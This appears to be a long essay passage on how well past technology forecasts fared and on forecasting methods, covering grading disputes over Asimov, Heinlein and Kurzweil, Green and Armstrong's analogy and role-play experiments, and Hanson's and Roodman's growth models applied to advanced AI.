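Luu graded predictions as written. If a sentence joined several claims with "and", all of them had to be true, so adding detail made a prediction more likely to fail. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the part about books and marked the prediction wrong. He counted near misses as misses and left out anything that an author said "may" happen, since such a claim cannot fail. He was more lenient about Dixon's reasoning, and marked the prediction that software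 would always have bugs as correct even though Dixon wrongly thought the reason was that programmers had to rewrite it for each new generation of chips.

For contrast, Luu added some forecasters he remembered as good. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing, and scored 50%. Microsoft's leaders foresaw in 1990s memos that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu could not score the memos because they gave no timetable, but he thought their general picture was uncannily accurate.

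Luu thinks the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes, while the worse ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything and knew each subject only superficially. Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an ever faster rate when, as Luu recalls, undergraduates were learning why that would be hard. Dixon expected the price of telephone lines to fall, which it did, and concluded that by 2005 most households in rich countries would have several numbers. He also expected mobile phones to take over most of the uses of landlines. These two forecasts conflict, because the move to mobile phones removed the reason for wanting more lines at home.

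The explanation is plausible, but Luu's evidence for it is weak. He acknowledges that he chose the good forecasters because he knew they had done well. Most of them were also looking ahead ten years or less in their own trade. Someone else could have searched the same industry for experts who were confidently wrong. Luu mentions one, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

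### One prediction under several rules

Around 1949 Heinlein predicted that all aircraft would be "controlled by a giant radar net run on a continent-wide basis" by an electronic brain. Arb's data first listed this prediction as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the United States Air Force had a flying command post. A reader of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong objected that Heinlein clearly meant a central computer flying the planes. Arb's data collector agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous. The reader still considered the prediction a complete miss, and quoted a 1980 comment by Heinlein that such a system "ought to be built", which implies that nobody had built it by then.

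Heinlein's score rises if the radar net is graded as right. Karnofsky's calculation excludes it if it is graded as ambiguous, while Luu's rule lowers the score for a near miss. A generous grader who looked only at the general direction might count it as right, since air traffic control does rely on radar and computers across whole continents, though human controllers still give the instructions.

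Changing one of Heinlein's 19 successes to a failure would lower his success rate only from 32% to 30% of his sixty settled predictions, but disputed grades are common. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov on roughly Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions he could match with Arb's, the model gave seven the same grade, and it was generally harsher. The number of predictions in the article was also uncertain. One model found between 6 and 17 from run to run, and a more consistent one found between 12 and 17. It seems to have merged some claims about space that Arb had counted separately. Merging changes the score because one mistaken assumption can produce a dozen wrong predictions.

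Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. A business partner of his claimed that 127 of 147 predictions (86%) were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who graded the predictions he made in 1999 found that, for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, they marked 52% as outright false, and failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

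Luu objected to how the 2019 figures were calculated. The volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, and the published percentages pooled all their votes, 12% of which were "true". When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction instead, only 3 out of 105 came out as true. He was right that pooled votes cannot give the share of predictions that came true. However, averaging pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale. If four people vote "true" and one votes "false", the average is only "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share rated plainly false, from 52% to about 30%. Luu cited the 3% to support his view that Kurzweil was nearly always wrong, but the averages fit better with the volunteers having disagreed about many of the predictions.

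A forecast's date matters as much as its wording. Luu marked as false Kurzweil's prediction that by 2019 creative computers would be making their own art and music in every field. Within about five years of that date, programs that produced pictures and songs on request were in wide use, so the prediction would still have been useful to someone planning a career in illustration in 1999. Luu argued against giving Kurzweil credit for boldness, because the predictions he got right were mostly dull ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse, and did nothing to support his theory of accelerating progress.

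### Why the verdicts differ

The grading rules explain only part of the disagreement. Luu accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists he assessed if near misses counted as failures, although he would have excluded some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a passage made up mostly of questions about how computers might affect professional sport.

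The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of forecasters. Wikipedia's futurists were largely people who had become known for predicting enormous changes. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be too exciting, such as that the first visits to other planets would be by machines that did not land. But Karnofsky's own selection may have favored successful forecasters. One reader on LessWrong suggested that science fiction writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous would never have joined the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov was not a random clever person, since he was already a well-known popular science writer who discussed the future on television.

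Neither verdict has a proper baseline. Karnofsky admits that getting half of one's predictions right could be good, or could be no better than listing things that might happen and tossing a coin for each. The answer depends on how likely the predictions looked at the time. If well-informed people would have given each of ten independent predictions a 10% chance, a writer would get five or more right by luck only about once in 600 attempts. If they would have given each a 90% chance, five right would be a very poor result.

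Nobody recorded such probabilities for Asimov or Kurzweil, and a difficulty rating that graders assign decades later is a poor substitute. Other studies have the same problem. Karnofsky mentions a 2002 assessment of *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which found about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Two further studies found 76% and 37%. One can't say which of these groups did best without knowing how hard their predictions were. One LessWrong reader suggested finding out what sceptics said about the same predictions at the time, which would at least show whether the futurists did better than the sceptics.

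The economist Bryan Caplan's betting record shows that a forecaster can score highly without foreseeing large changes. He has reported winning all 23 of his public bets, usually against people who expected drastic change. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and he won by a month. His method requires good judgement about which bets to take, but it cannot show what a changed world would look like, because he rarely bets on a large change until it is nearly certain.

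### Watkins's hundred years

Forecasts for a century ahead are much rarer. In December 1900 John Elfreth Watkins published a list of them in the *Ladies' Home Journal*. Mind Matters' *What Goes Right and Wrong When We Predict a High-Tech Future* describes some of his successes and failures. Watkins wrote that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would be able to talk to his wife in Chicago, and he foresaw high-speed trains and something like fast food. But he saw little commercial future for the aeroplane, and he thought a trip from a suburban home to the office would take a few minutes and cost a penny.

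Watkins expected horses to be almost extinct, with only the rich keeping a few. He was right that horses would stop pulling ploughs and carriages, which a breeder of 1800 could not have known. But he was wrong that they would nearly die out, because millions of people who were not rich kept riding for pleasure. Whether a grader would mark him right depends on whether the question is about transport or about horses.

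Watkins also predicted that Americans would live fifty years on average instead of thirty-five. Life expectancy in the United States was about 77 in 2000, so he was right that it would rise but greatly underestimated how much. This was partly because his starting figure was too low. Later estimates put life expectancy in 1900 at about 47, so the country had nearly reached his forecast for 2000 when he made it.

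French artists of the same period drew picture cards of life in the year 2000, and these often contain incongruent forecasts too. Mind Matters describes one in which a couple hails a flying taxi while dressed in the fashion of the artist's own time. The man wears spats and carries a cane, and the woman has a parasol and an enormous feathered hat.

### The end of work in 1964

Kurzweil and Dixon expected too much change, and so did people with far better academic credentials. In March 1964 a committee sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had already won two Nobel Prizes, and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who later won one. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The signatories thought cybernation would soon let industry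 produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers.

Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, an issue of a newsletter on the politics of AI, quotes the memorandum at length. The memorandum's signatories wanted to ease the transition from a society in which full employment was the norm to one in which the norm would be either "non-employment, in the traditional sense of productive work", or work on valuable tasks not then considered production. They called for public measures that went radically beyond anything the government was considering.

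The United States had about 69 million people in work in 1964, the year of the memorandum, and about 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was lower. The signatories were right that machines would take over a great deal of factory work, and manufacturing's share of American jobs roughly halved over the period. But they did not allow for how people would spend the savings. As goods became cheaper, consumers spent more on health care, education, restaurants and other services that still needed human workers. The memorandum's forecast was therefore incongruent in its own way, because it assumed that production would be transformed while people's wants stayed much the same.

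The memorandum gave no firm date for the end of work, so its defenders could say that it was merely early. But it called for immediate action, so the delay is part of its failure. The guaranteed income it proposed might have been a good policy for other reasons, but as preparation for mass non-employment it would have come at least a generation too soon.

Forecasts of disaster have fared no better. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich took up Malthus's theme and announced that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. When starvation did not occur on that scale, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu looked informally at other pessimists and thought they were no more accurate than the optimists.

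Free Systems treats the memorandum as a warning against confident prediction, but adds that AI feels different to anyone who has used it to write software. That feeling is weak evidence, because Pauling and Myrdal presumably felt the same about the machines of their time. The failure of the 1964 forecast is also weak evidence that AI will not affect employment, because those machines could do only a narrow range of work, and displaced workers moved into jobs that no machine could do. Whether such jobs will remain depends on what AI can do.

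### Fifty years ahead

*Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impressions from tracking down old technology predictions and reading histories of invention, not a systematic survey. In the author's view, futurists were far better than educated opinion at foreseeing what would become feasible, as long as they respected known physics. They were often too optimistic about dates, and like everyone else they showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of new technology.

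Arb's figures allow a rough test of the last point, because they separate predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right about 73% of the first kind and 32% of the second, Clarke about 51% and 40%, and Heinlein about 41% and 19%. All three did worse on effects, although Asimov's 73% rests on only fifteen predictions. An observer in 1964 could reasonably have trusted Asimov's prediction of a telephone with a screen, but should have been more careful about his predictions for the society that would use it.

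These results apply to forecasts made about thirty to fifty years ahead. The evidence on hundred-year forecasts consists of single cases such as Watkins, and any long list of predictions will contain a few correct ones.

Karnofsky used the record to defend forecasts about AI. He argued that Asimov and his colleagues were mostly guessing, whereas researchers have spent thousands of hours on AI forecasts, surveyed hundreds of experts and practised attaching probabilities to their beliefs. In his view, their predictions would deserve to be taken seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's. Luu replied that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it. In one of the reports Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ran from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thought the estimate of that fall in price was itself a guess.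 A reader on LessWrong objected that Karnofsky was predicting AI that does science better and faster than people do, which is a much larger change than a telephone with a screen, so the success rate for predictions of the second kind may not apply to the first. Even within Arb's study, the share of difficult predictions that came true ranged from 6% for Heinlein to 58% for Clarke, and a forecaster of AI cannot tell from the record which rate to expect.

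Faster change would make the record still less useful. If technology began to advance ten times as fast as it did in Asimov's day, a five-year forecast would have to cover as much change as his fifty-year forecast for 2014. A rule such as "trust predictions up to fifty years" would then be wrong by a factor of ten. The usual correction for futurists' enthusiasm could also mislead. Kurzweil, the 1964 memorandum and most of Luu's futurists predicted too much too soon, so a reader who learned from their mistakes would become suspicious of every large claim. That suspicion would have worked well for most of the twentieth century, but in 1800 it would have led the reader to expect the next two hundred years to look much like the previous two hundred.

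## Experiments on forecasting by analogy and by role play

The scores of Asimov and the other futurists lacked a proper baseline. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, ran experiments that had one. They described real conflicts with the names disguised and asked people to choose each outcome from a list of three to six. The baseline for every method was random choice, which would have been right about 28% of the time on average.

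Most of the experiments used the same eight conflicts. In one, artists in the Netherlands, renamed "Histavia", had occupied a major museum to demand money from the government. In another, set in 1975, Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam that was holding back the Euphrates. The rest concerned a corporate takeover, American footballers' pay, a nurses' pay dispute, one employee's grievance, a manufacturer's investment in new technology, and a plan to sell household appliances through supermarkets. Green and Armstrong excluded answers from anyone who recognised the case.

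### Listing analogies before forecasting

Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who forecast by analogy look for one case that supports what they already expect, then stop. Their example, in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The officials who approved it relied on Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and looked no further, although Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

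They also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum. The members guessed that their proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had long experience of such work, to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Its most experienced member had known about the earlier projects but did not use that knowledge until Kahneman asked him about them.

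In their procedure, an administrator describes the conflict and recruits experts who are likely to know of similar ones. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how they resemble the conflict and how they differ, and rates their similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also marks which of the listed outcomes is closest to how each case ended. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which in these experiments was to take the outcome marked for the case rated most similar.

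One expert with more than twenty years' experience of managing conflicts supplied three analogies for the takeover and rated their similarity to it. A bank takeover, rated 8, implied that the bidder would buy the whole company for about its original offer. A merger of government agencies, rated 4, implied a much higher price, and a merger of two facilities, rated 3, implied that the bidder would buy only the mobile phone business. The rule therefore predicted a full takeover at about the original price. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, identifies the companies as Alltel and CenturyTel. Alltel bought only the mobile business, as the lowest-rated analogy had implied.

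The takeover was the hardest of the eight conflicts to forecast, and the method did better on the others. Experts recruited through e-mail lists for specialists in conflict and forecasting made 97 forecasts using analogies and 106 using unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, report that 46% of the forecasts from structured analogies were right, compared with 32% of the unaided ones. According to the 2004 version of the paper, accuracy with analogies was 38% when an expert offered one analogy and 56% when they offered two or more. It reached 60% for experts who offered at least two and had direct experience of the closest one, but that group made only 23 forecasts.

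People with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than people with fewer. Experts who discussed the problem with colleagues took longer and were no more accurate. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies he or she had just listed. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while the fixed rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time.

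### How strong the evidence for analogies is

The gap between 32% and 46% comes from only eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong tested it by assuming that the two methods were equally good, so each conflict was equally likely to favour either one. Of the 256 ways to assign eight winners, 11 produce a total gap at least as large as the one they found, a probability of about 4%.

A more serious weakness is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. When experts were asked for analogies and could think of none, their forecasts were counted as unaided. These make up 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts, including all those for the takeover and the dam. The dam also shows the largest gain, from 50% to 92%, and some of that gain may arise because the experts who thought of analogies already knew about such disputes and the others did not. Without those two conflicts, the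 average gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 10, and the same test gives a probability of about 11%.

The same doubt applies to the advantage of having several analogies. The rule used only the closest analogy, so a second one could help only if it was a closer match than the first. That may have happened, but experts who can recall several similar disputes may also understand disputes better. If so, asking the other experts for a second analogy would do little to improve their forecasts.

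Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. The experts supplied only about two analogies per forecast, far too few for a useful base rate, so the result isn't good evidence against using base rates. It suggests only that, with two or three analogies, following the closest one works better than taking a vote.

### Thinking about roles and acting them out

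Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes in a conflict. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to do this for nine conflicts. The naval students' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the other students' 33%, barely better than chance. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

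*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog review of the paper, describes how the two tasks differed. The role thinkers read about all the parties, then judged which decision each would prefer and how likely it was to happen. The role players read only their own part, put on a name badge, and met the other side as often as they liked until they reached a decision. Researchers call the second method *simulated interaction* and use the group's decision as the forecast, so the players don't have to predict anything.

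Green had compared role play with the judgement of specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The table shows his results for the eight original conflicts beside those for analogies, all as percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' occupation | 17 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 29 |
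| Company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Footballers' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 | 29 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 23 | 75 |
| Investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 | 22 | 59 |
| Dam on the Euphrates | 33 | 50 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 31 | 62 |

Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected the methods to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role players. The game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as students using unaided judgement, and role play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts.

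Repeating a role play improves its forecasts further. If a strike occurs in six sessions out of ten, a forecaster can report a 60% chance of a strike, or predict one. When Green took the most common outcome of the sessions for each conflict, he got seven of the eight right, against three for the game theorists. But the method needs many participants. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that it took 492 to produce 105 forecasts.

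### Several rounds of action and reaction

In an article for Wharton, Armstrong argues that experts forecast conflicts poorly because conflicts often involve "several rounds of action and reaction". To predict how a strike will end, an expert has to guess the union's first demand, the employer's reply, the union's response, and so on. As with the steps of a detailed scenario, each added move makes the expert less likely to get the whole sequence right. Different sequences can lead to the same settlement, so the expert may still predict the right outcome, but errors accumulate. In a role play, participants respond to each other's actual moves, so nobody has to hold the whole sequence in mind.

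Armstrong had made this mistake himself. When he and his fellow editors of a journal were negotiating royalties with its publisher, he was confident that the two sides would agree, but they did not. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reports that when he later had people act out the negotiation, 42% of the sessions ended without agreement. Only 12% of the people who just gave an opinion predicted that outcome.

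Armstrong also checked whether role players did better simply because they had read about the roles. He gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs and asked them to discuss two of the conflicts from the parties' points of view before predicting the result. Their forecasts were almost the same as those of pairs who had not seen the descriptions. This partly answers the 2014 review's objection that the role-thinking study compared individuals with groups. Groups who only think about roles may do as badly as individuals, but Armstrong tested only pairs, and on only two conflicts.

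Another of Armstrong's cases fits the explanation less well. American regulators had recommended that the drug company Upjohn withdraw a drug called Panalba, and its board had to decide how to respond. Armstrong asked groups to play the board, but nobody played the regulators, so the two sides could not react to each other. Even so, 76% of the groups chose what Upjohn had done, which was to keep selling the drug and fight the ban. Only 34% of the people he asked for a prediction expected this.

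Discussion among people on the same side may have decided the outcome in the Upjohn case. When other researchers asked individuals to imagine being board members and vote alone, 39% would have withdrawn the drug, but none of the groups that played the board together withdrew it. Armstrong's explanation is probably too narrow, because one person also has trouble predicting what several colleagues will talk one another into.

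The 1800 thought experiment requires a kind of role thinking, since a modern reader has to imagine how someone in 1800 would interpret a strange glimpse of the future. The 31% and 33% figures do not apply directly, because interpreting a picture is different from settling a dispute. But they suggest that a vivid sense of how an observer would react is poor evidence of how a real one would have reacted.

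### Objections to the experiments

Almost all this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who developed the methods. In 2005 Green found no comparisons of the methods other than his own and Armstrong's. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, reviewed Green's first study for bias and concluded that the design favoured game theory, but Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Other researchers have since tried looser forms of the analogy method on large public projects and also found them better than unaided judgement.

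Some commentators suggested that Green's first conflicts were unsuited to game theory. He responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict, including the takeover and the dam. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but role play was right 63% of the time on the same three conflicts. Green concedes there is no sign that any of the game theorists built a formal model, so he tested what they know, which may differ from what they could predict by working through such a model.

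The choice of conflicts may also have made role play look better than it is. Armstrong admits that researchers looking for interesting past cases may pick those that surprised the experts. The footballers' dispute is an exception, because he wrote the description before negotiations began and published his prediction of a strike more than two months before it happened.

### From a short dispute to a distant period

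In all these experiments, the participants received a list that contained the right answer or something close to it. For six of the eight conflicts, Green had drawn up the list after the conflict was over. An observer in 1800 would have had to write the list before choosing from it. If the list left out what actually happened, choosing carefully would not have helped. A list of the possible effects of a mine pump would almost certainly have left out a warmer climate.

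The experts also had plenty of cases to draw on, because takeover bids and nurses' requests for more pay are common. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that analogies are "not useful for large environmental changes, new strategies, or new situations". That is too strong if it means that forecasters should ignore analogies, but these experiments don't contradict it. They show that experts can make better use of analogies between takeovers in the same kind of economy, but they didn't test analogies between eras.

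Armstrong recommended role play for forecasting large changes and gave a suggestive example. In 1999 New Zealand's government split its electricity generator into three new companies. Managers at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the managers of these rivals to learn how the new market would behave. They disliked the result because it contradicted their beliefs, and they ignored it. Armstrong reports that the role play was right. But these managers were playing other managers in their own industry. A farmer of 1800 asked to play an office worker of 2000 would bring his own aims and habits to the part. People who play an AI system, for instance in the tabletop exercises behind AI 2027, may have similar trouble because they bring human motives to the part.

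Role play also seems to lose its advantage when there are many parties. Between 1908 and 1984, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions that correctly predicted the presidential nominee of the party out of office 13 times out of 18. In the 12 cases where an opinion poll was also available, the convention and the poll were each right eight times. Industrialisation involved far more people than a party convention, and much of it was the combined result of many people's actions, which nobody in a role play would have been trying to bring about.

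Before arguing that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution or the rise of human intelligence, a forecaster can write down several other possible analogies, how each differs from AI, and how each ended. This precaution takes little effort and is the most useful lesson from the experiments. Deciding beforehand how those cases will determine the forecast also helps, since experts who overruled their own analogies did badly. These steps won't make forecasts about AI as accurate as the best group's forecasts about takeovers and strikes, because those experts had direct experience of their closest analogy and nobody alive remembers Britain before steam power.

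## The Industrial Revolution as a model for the arrival of advanced AI

Forecasters have very few precedents for AI on the scale of the whole world economy, and most use the spread of farming and the rise of industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quantified both and asked what the next change in the series would be. He revised the paper until December 2000, and the figures in the table come from the May 2000 version.

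### Hanson's growth modes

A *growth mode* is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson looked for such periods in estimates of world output covering two million years. Nobody recorded output for almost all of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred most of the estimates from population. This works for the centuries before industry, when output and population grew roughly together.

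Hanson found that three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, were enough to reproduce the 54 estimates in the series. He also listed the growth of the largest animal brains as a possible earlier mode, though he admitted that this is not obviously economic growth.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
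| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times |

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by 246, the speed-up from hunting to farming, gives 1.3 weeks. Dividing by 144, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives 2.3 weeks, and the speed-up from brains to hunting gives about 2.2 weeks. (Hanson printed 2.1, presumably because he rounded later.) An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

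He estimated the date of the next growth mode by counting doublings. World output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so on this count the next mode is overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode will arrive in 2072.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argued from the size of the jump to its likely cause. Farming, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so improving only one of them could not speed up the whole economy so much. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a machine that did most human mental work would affect nearly everything, and factories could make these machines much faster than parents can raise and educate workers. Hanson expected the machines to be copies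 of human brains, an idea he later wrote a book about. His case for AI as the cause therefore comes from economics, and he uses the historical series only for the size of the jump.

### The two-week figure

Hanson's estimate of the doubling time changed a good deal between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he sent to a mailing list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. The 2000 paper includes a second fit to the same data, which adds exponential terms together and gives a range of about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the series "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In the 2008 article, he started from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 and 250 and arrived at "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months.

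The difference between 6.3 and 15 years comes from the formula he preferred for joining an old mode, *x*, to a new one, *y*:

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The larger of the two terms takes over almost at once if *a* is large, and very slowly if *a* is close to zero. Hanson's best fit put *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change to industry it was only 0.094, perhaps because better farming released workers for the factories and the factories supplied the farms. On this fit, the industrial part of the economy overtook the older part only in 2020, and the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century was a stage halfway through the changeover.

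We can now check that prediction. In the formula, the economy at the crossover grows at the average of the old and new rates. The farming rate is tiny, so output should have been doubling about every 12.6 years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) estimated that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Replacing 6.3 years with 19 in the calculation reduces the latest speed-up from 144 to 48 and makes the next doubling time one to five months. This is a large correction, but an economy that doubled every five months would still be unprecedented.

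The method looks better when applied to the past. Someone in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups, which gives a next doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 to 19 years, so the forecast would have been too fast, but much closer than expecting output to keep doubling every nine centuries. The forecast date would have been far too late, because assuming that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting puts the takeover by industry around AD 3200.

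Hanson found the same weakness when he refitted his model using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, but the crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060. The exercise for 1700 also makes his method look better than it would have been at the time, because nobody then could have known how fast hunters multiplied or had any reason to divide the past into these modes.

### Separate jumps or one long acceleration

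Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, accepts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but notes that either a new growth mode or a continuous acceleration could explain this. Roodman tested the continuous acceleration explanation on output since 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, while a bigger economy grows faster if *B* is above zero. A comment evidently by Roodman, in the discussion of Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, gives his estimate of *B* as about 0.55.

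With that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The sum 1 + 0.68 + 0.68² and so on never exceeds about 3.2, so infinitely many doublings fit into little more than three times the length of the first. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. He called this an impossible future, and recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extrapolated population growth to infinity, dating it, evidently as a joke, to Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

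Output has also fallen below Roodman's central curve. On that curve, output doubles between 2019 and about 2028, but at recent growth of around 3% a year, doubling will take until the 2040s. Roodman himself simulated each period from earlier data and found that actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while growth since 1990 was unusually low. The nineteenth-century results support Hanson's view that industry was a distinct break. The slow growth since 1990 is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating either model.

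Both models also depend on very uncertain historical data. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. He conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor". Later figures are less independent than they look. Angus Maddison's widely used series draws heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Hanson's series uses the same atlas, so agreement between the two confirms very little.

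Errors in single numbers may not matter much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that its overall conclusions do not seem to depend on the earliest estimates, and a rough test gives a similar result for Hanson's forecasts. If there had been a hundred thousand people two million years ago instead of ten thousand, the hunter population would have doubled only about every 375,000 years, and the shortest of Hanson's three forecasts would fall from 1.3 weeks to 0.8.

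It would matter much more if the early eras had no steady growth rate at all. In the discussion of his paper, Garfinkel said that if growth did not accelerate smoothly, then most likely each earlier era had irregular growth, with a rough ceiling on how fast anyone could grow. His paper also gathers radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in separate regions. If he is right, Hanson's ratio only compares two averages and does not describe a process that could repeat. The commenter who appears to be Roodman liked that part of the paper best, and gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

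### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine every discovery, invention and political idea from 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years of 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

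If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think this is closer to what AI would bring, because research would speed up while human brains, elections and court cases would not. They cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis and later wrote that if the decision had been due within twenty-four hours, it would have been different and much riskier.

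MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for such a speed-up on trends in research effort, with little reference to earlier eras, because the thought experiment gives no reason to expect one. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Early in 2025 they estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, as AI companies made models more efficient, while the hardware for running models grew about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the companies could run 25 times as many "AI researchers" each year as the year before. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. But if AI ever does as much research as people do, which they think is likely within two decades, total effort will from then on grow at close to the AI rate.

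They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. A rough calculation shows why. In an ordinary century, effort grows about fiftyfold, at 4% a year, and later discoveries use up that increase because they are harder to make. Making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes about ten times as much effort at each stage, so by the end of the decade effort must be about 500 times its starting level. Researchers who duplicate one another's work push the figure higher.

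In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows only fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They accept that experiments, laboratories and drug trials would slow research, so they raise the growth in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. The scenario still exceeds that by a wide margin, and they conclude that such progress is more likely than not. If output kept pace with technology, it would double about every two years, roughly fifty times more slowly than in Hanson's forecast.

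The margin is less reassuring than it looks, because extra thinking cannot shorten a step that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a trial that follows patients for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that they are averaging progress across fields, so enough of it in mathematics, computer science and simulation would make up for none in medicine. But a century of progress in mathematics would be very different from the century in their thought experiment, where most of the crises came from physical machines such as aircraft and bombs. Their argument about institutions is strongest if the acceleration also reaches engineering, which they expect to happen once robots can build factories and more robots.

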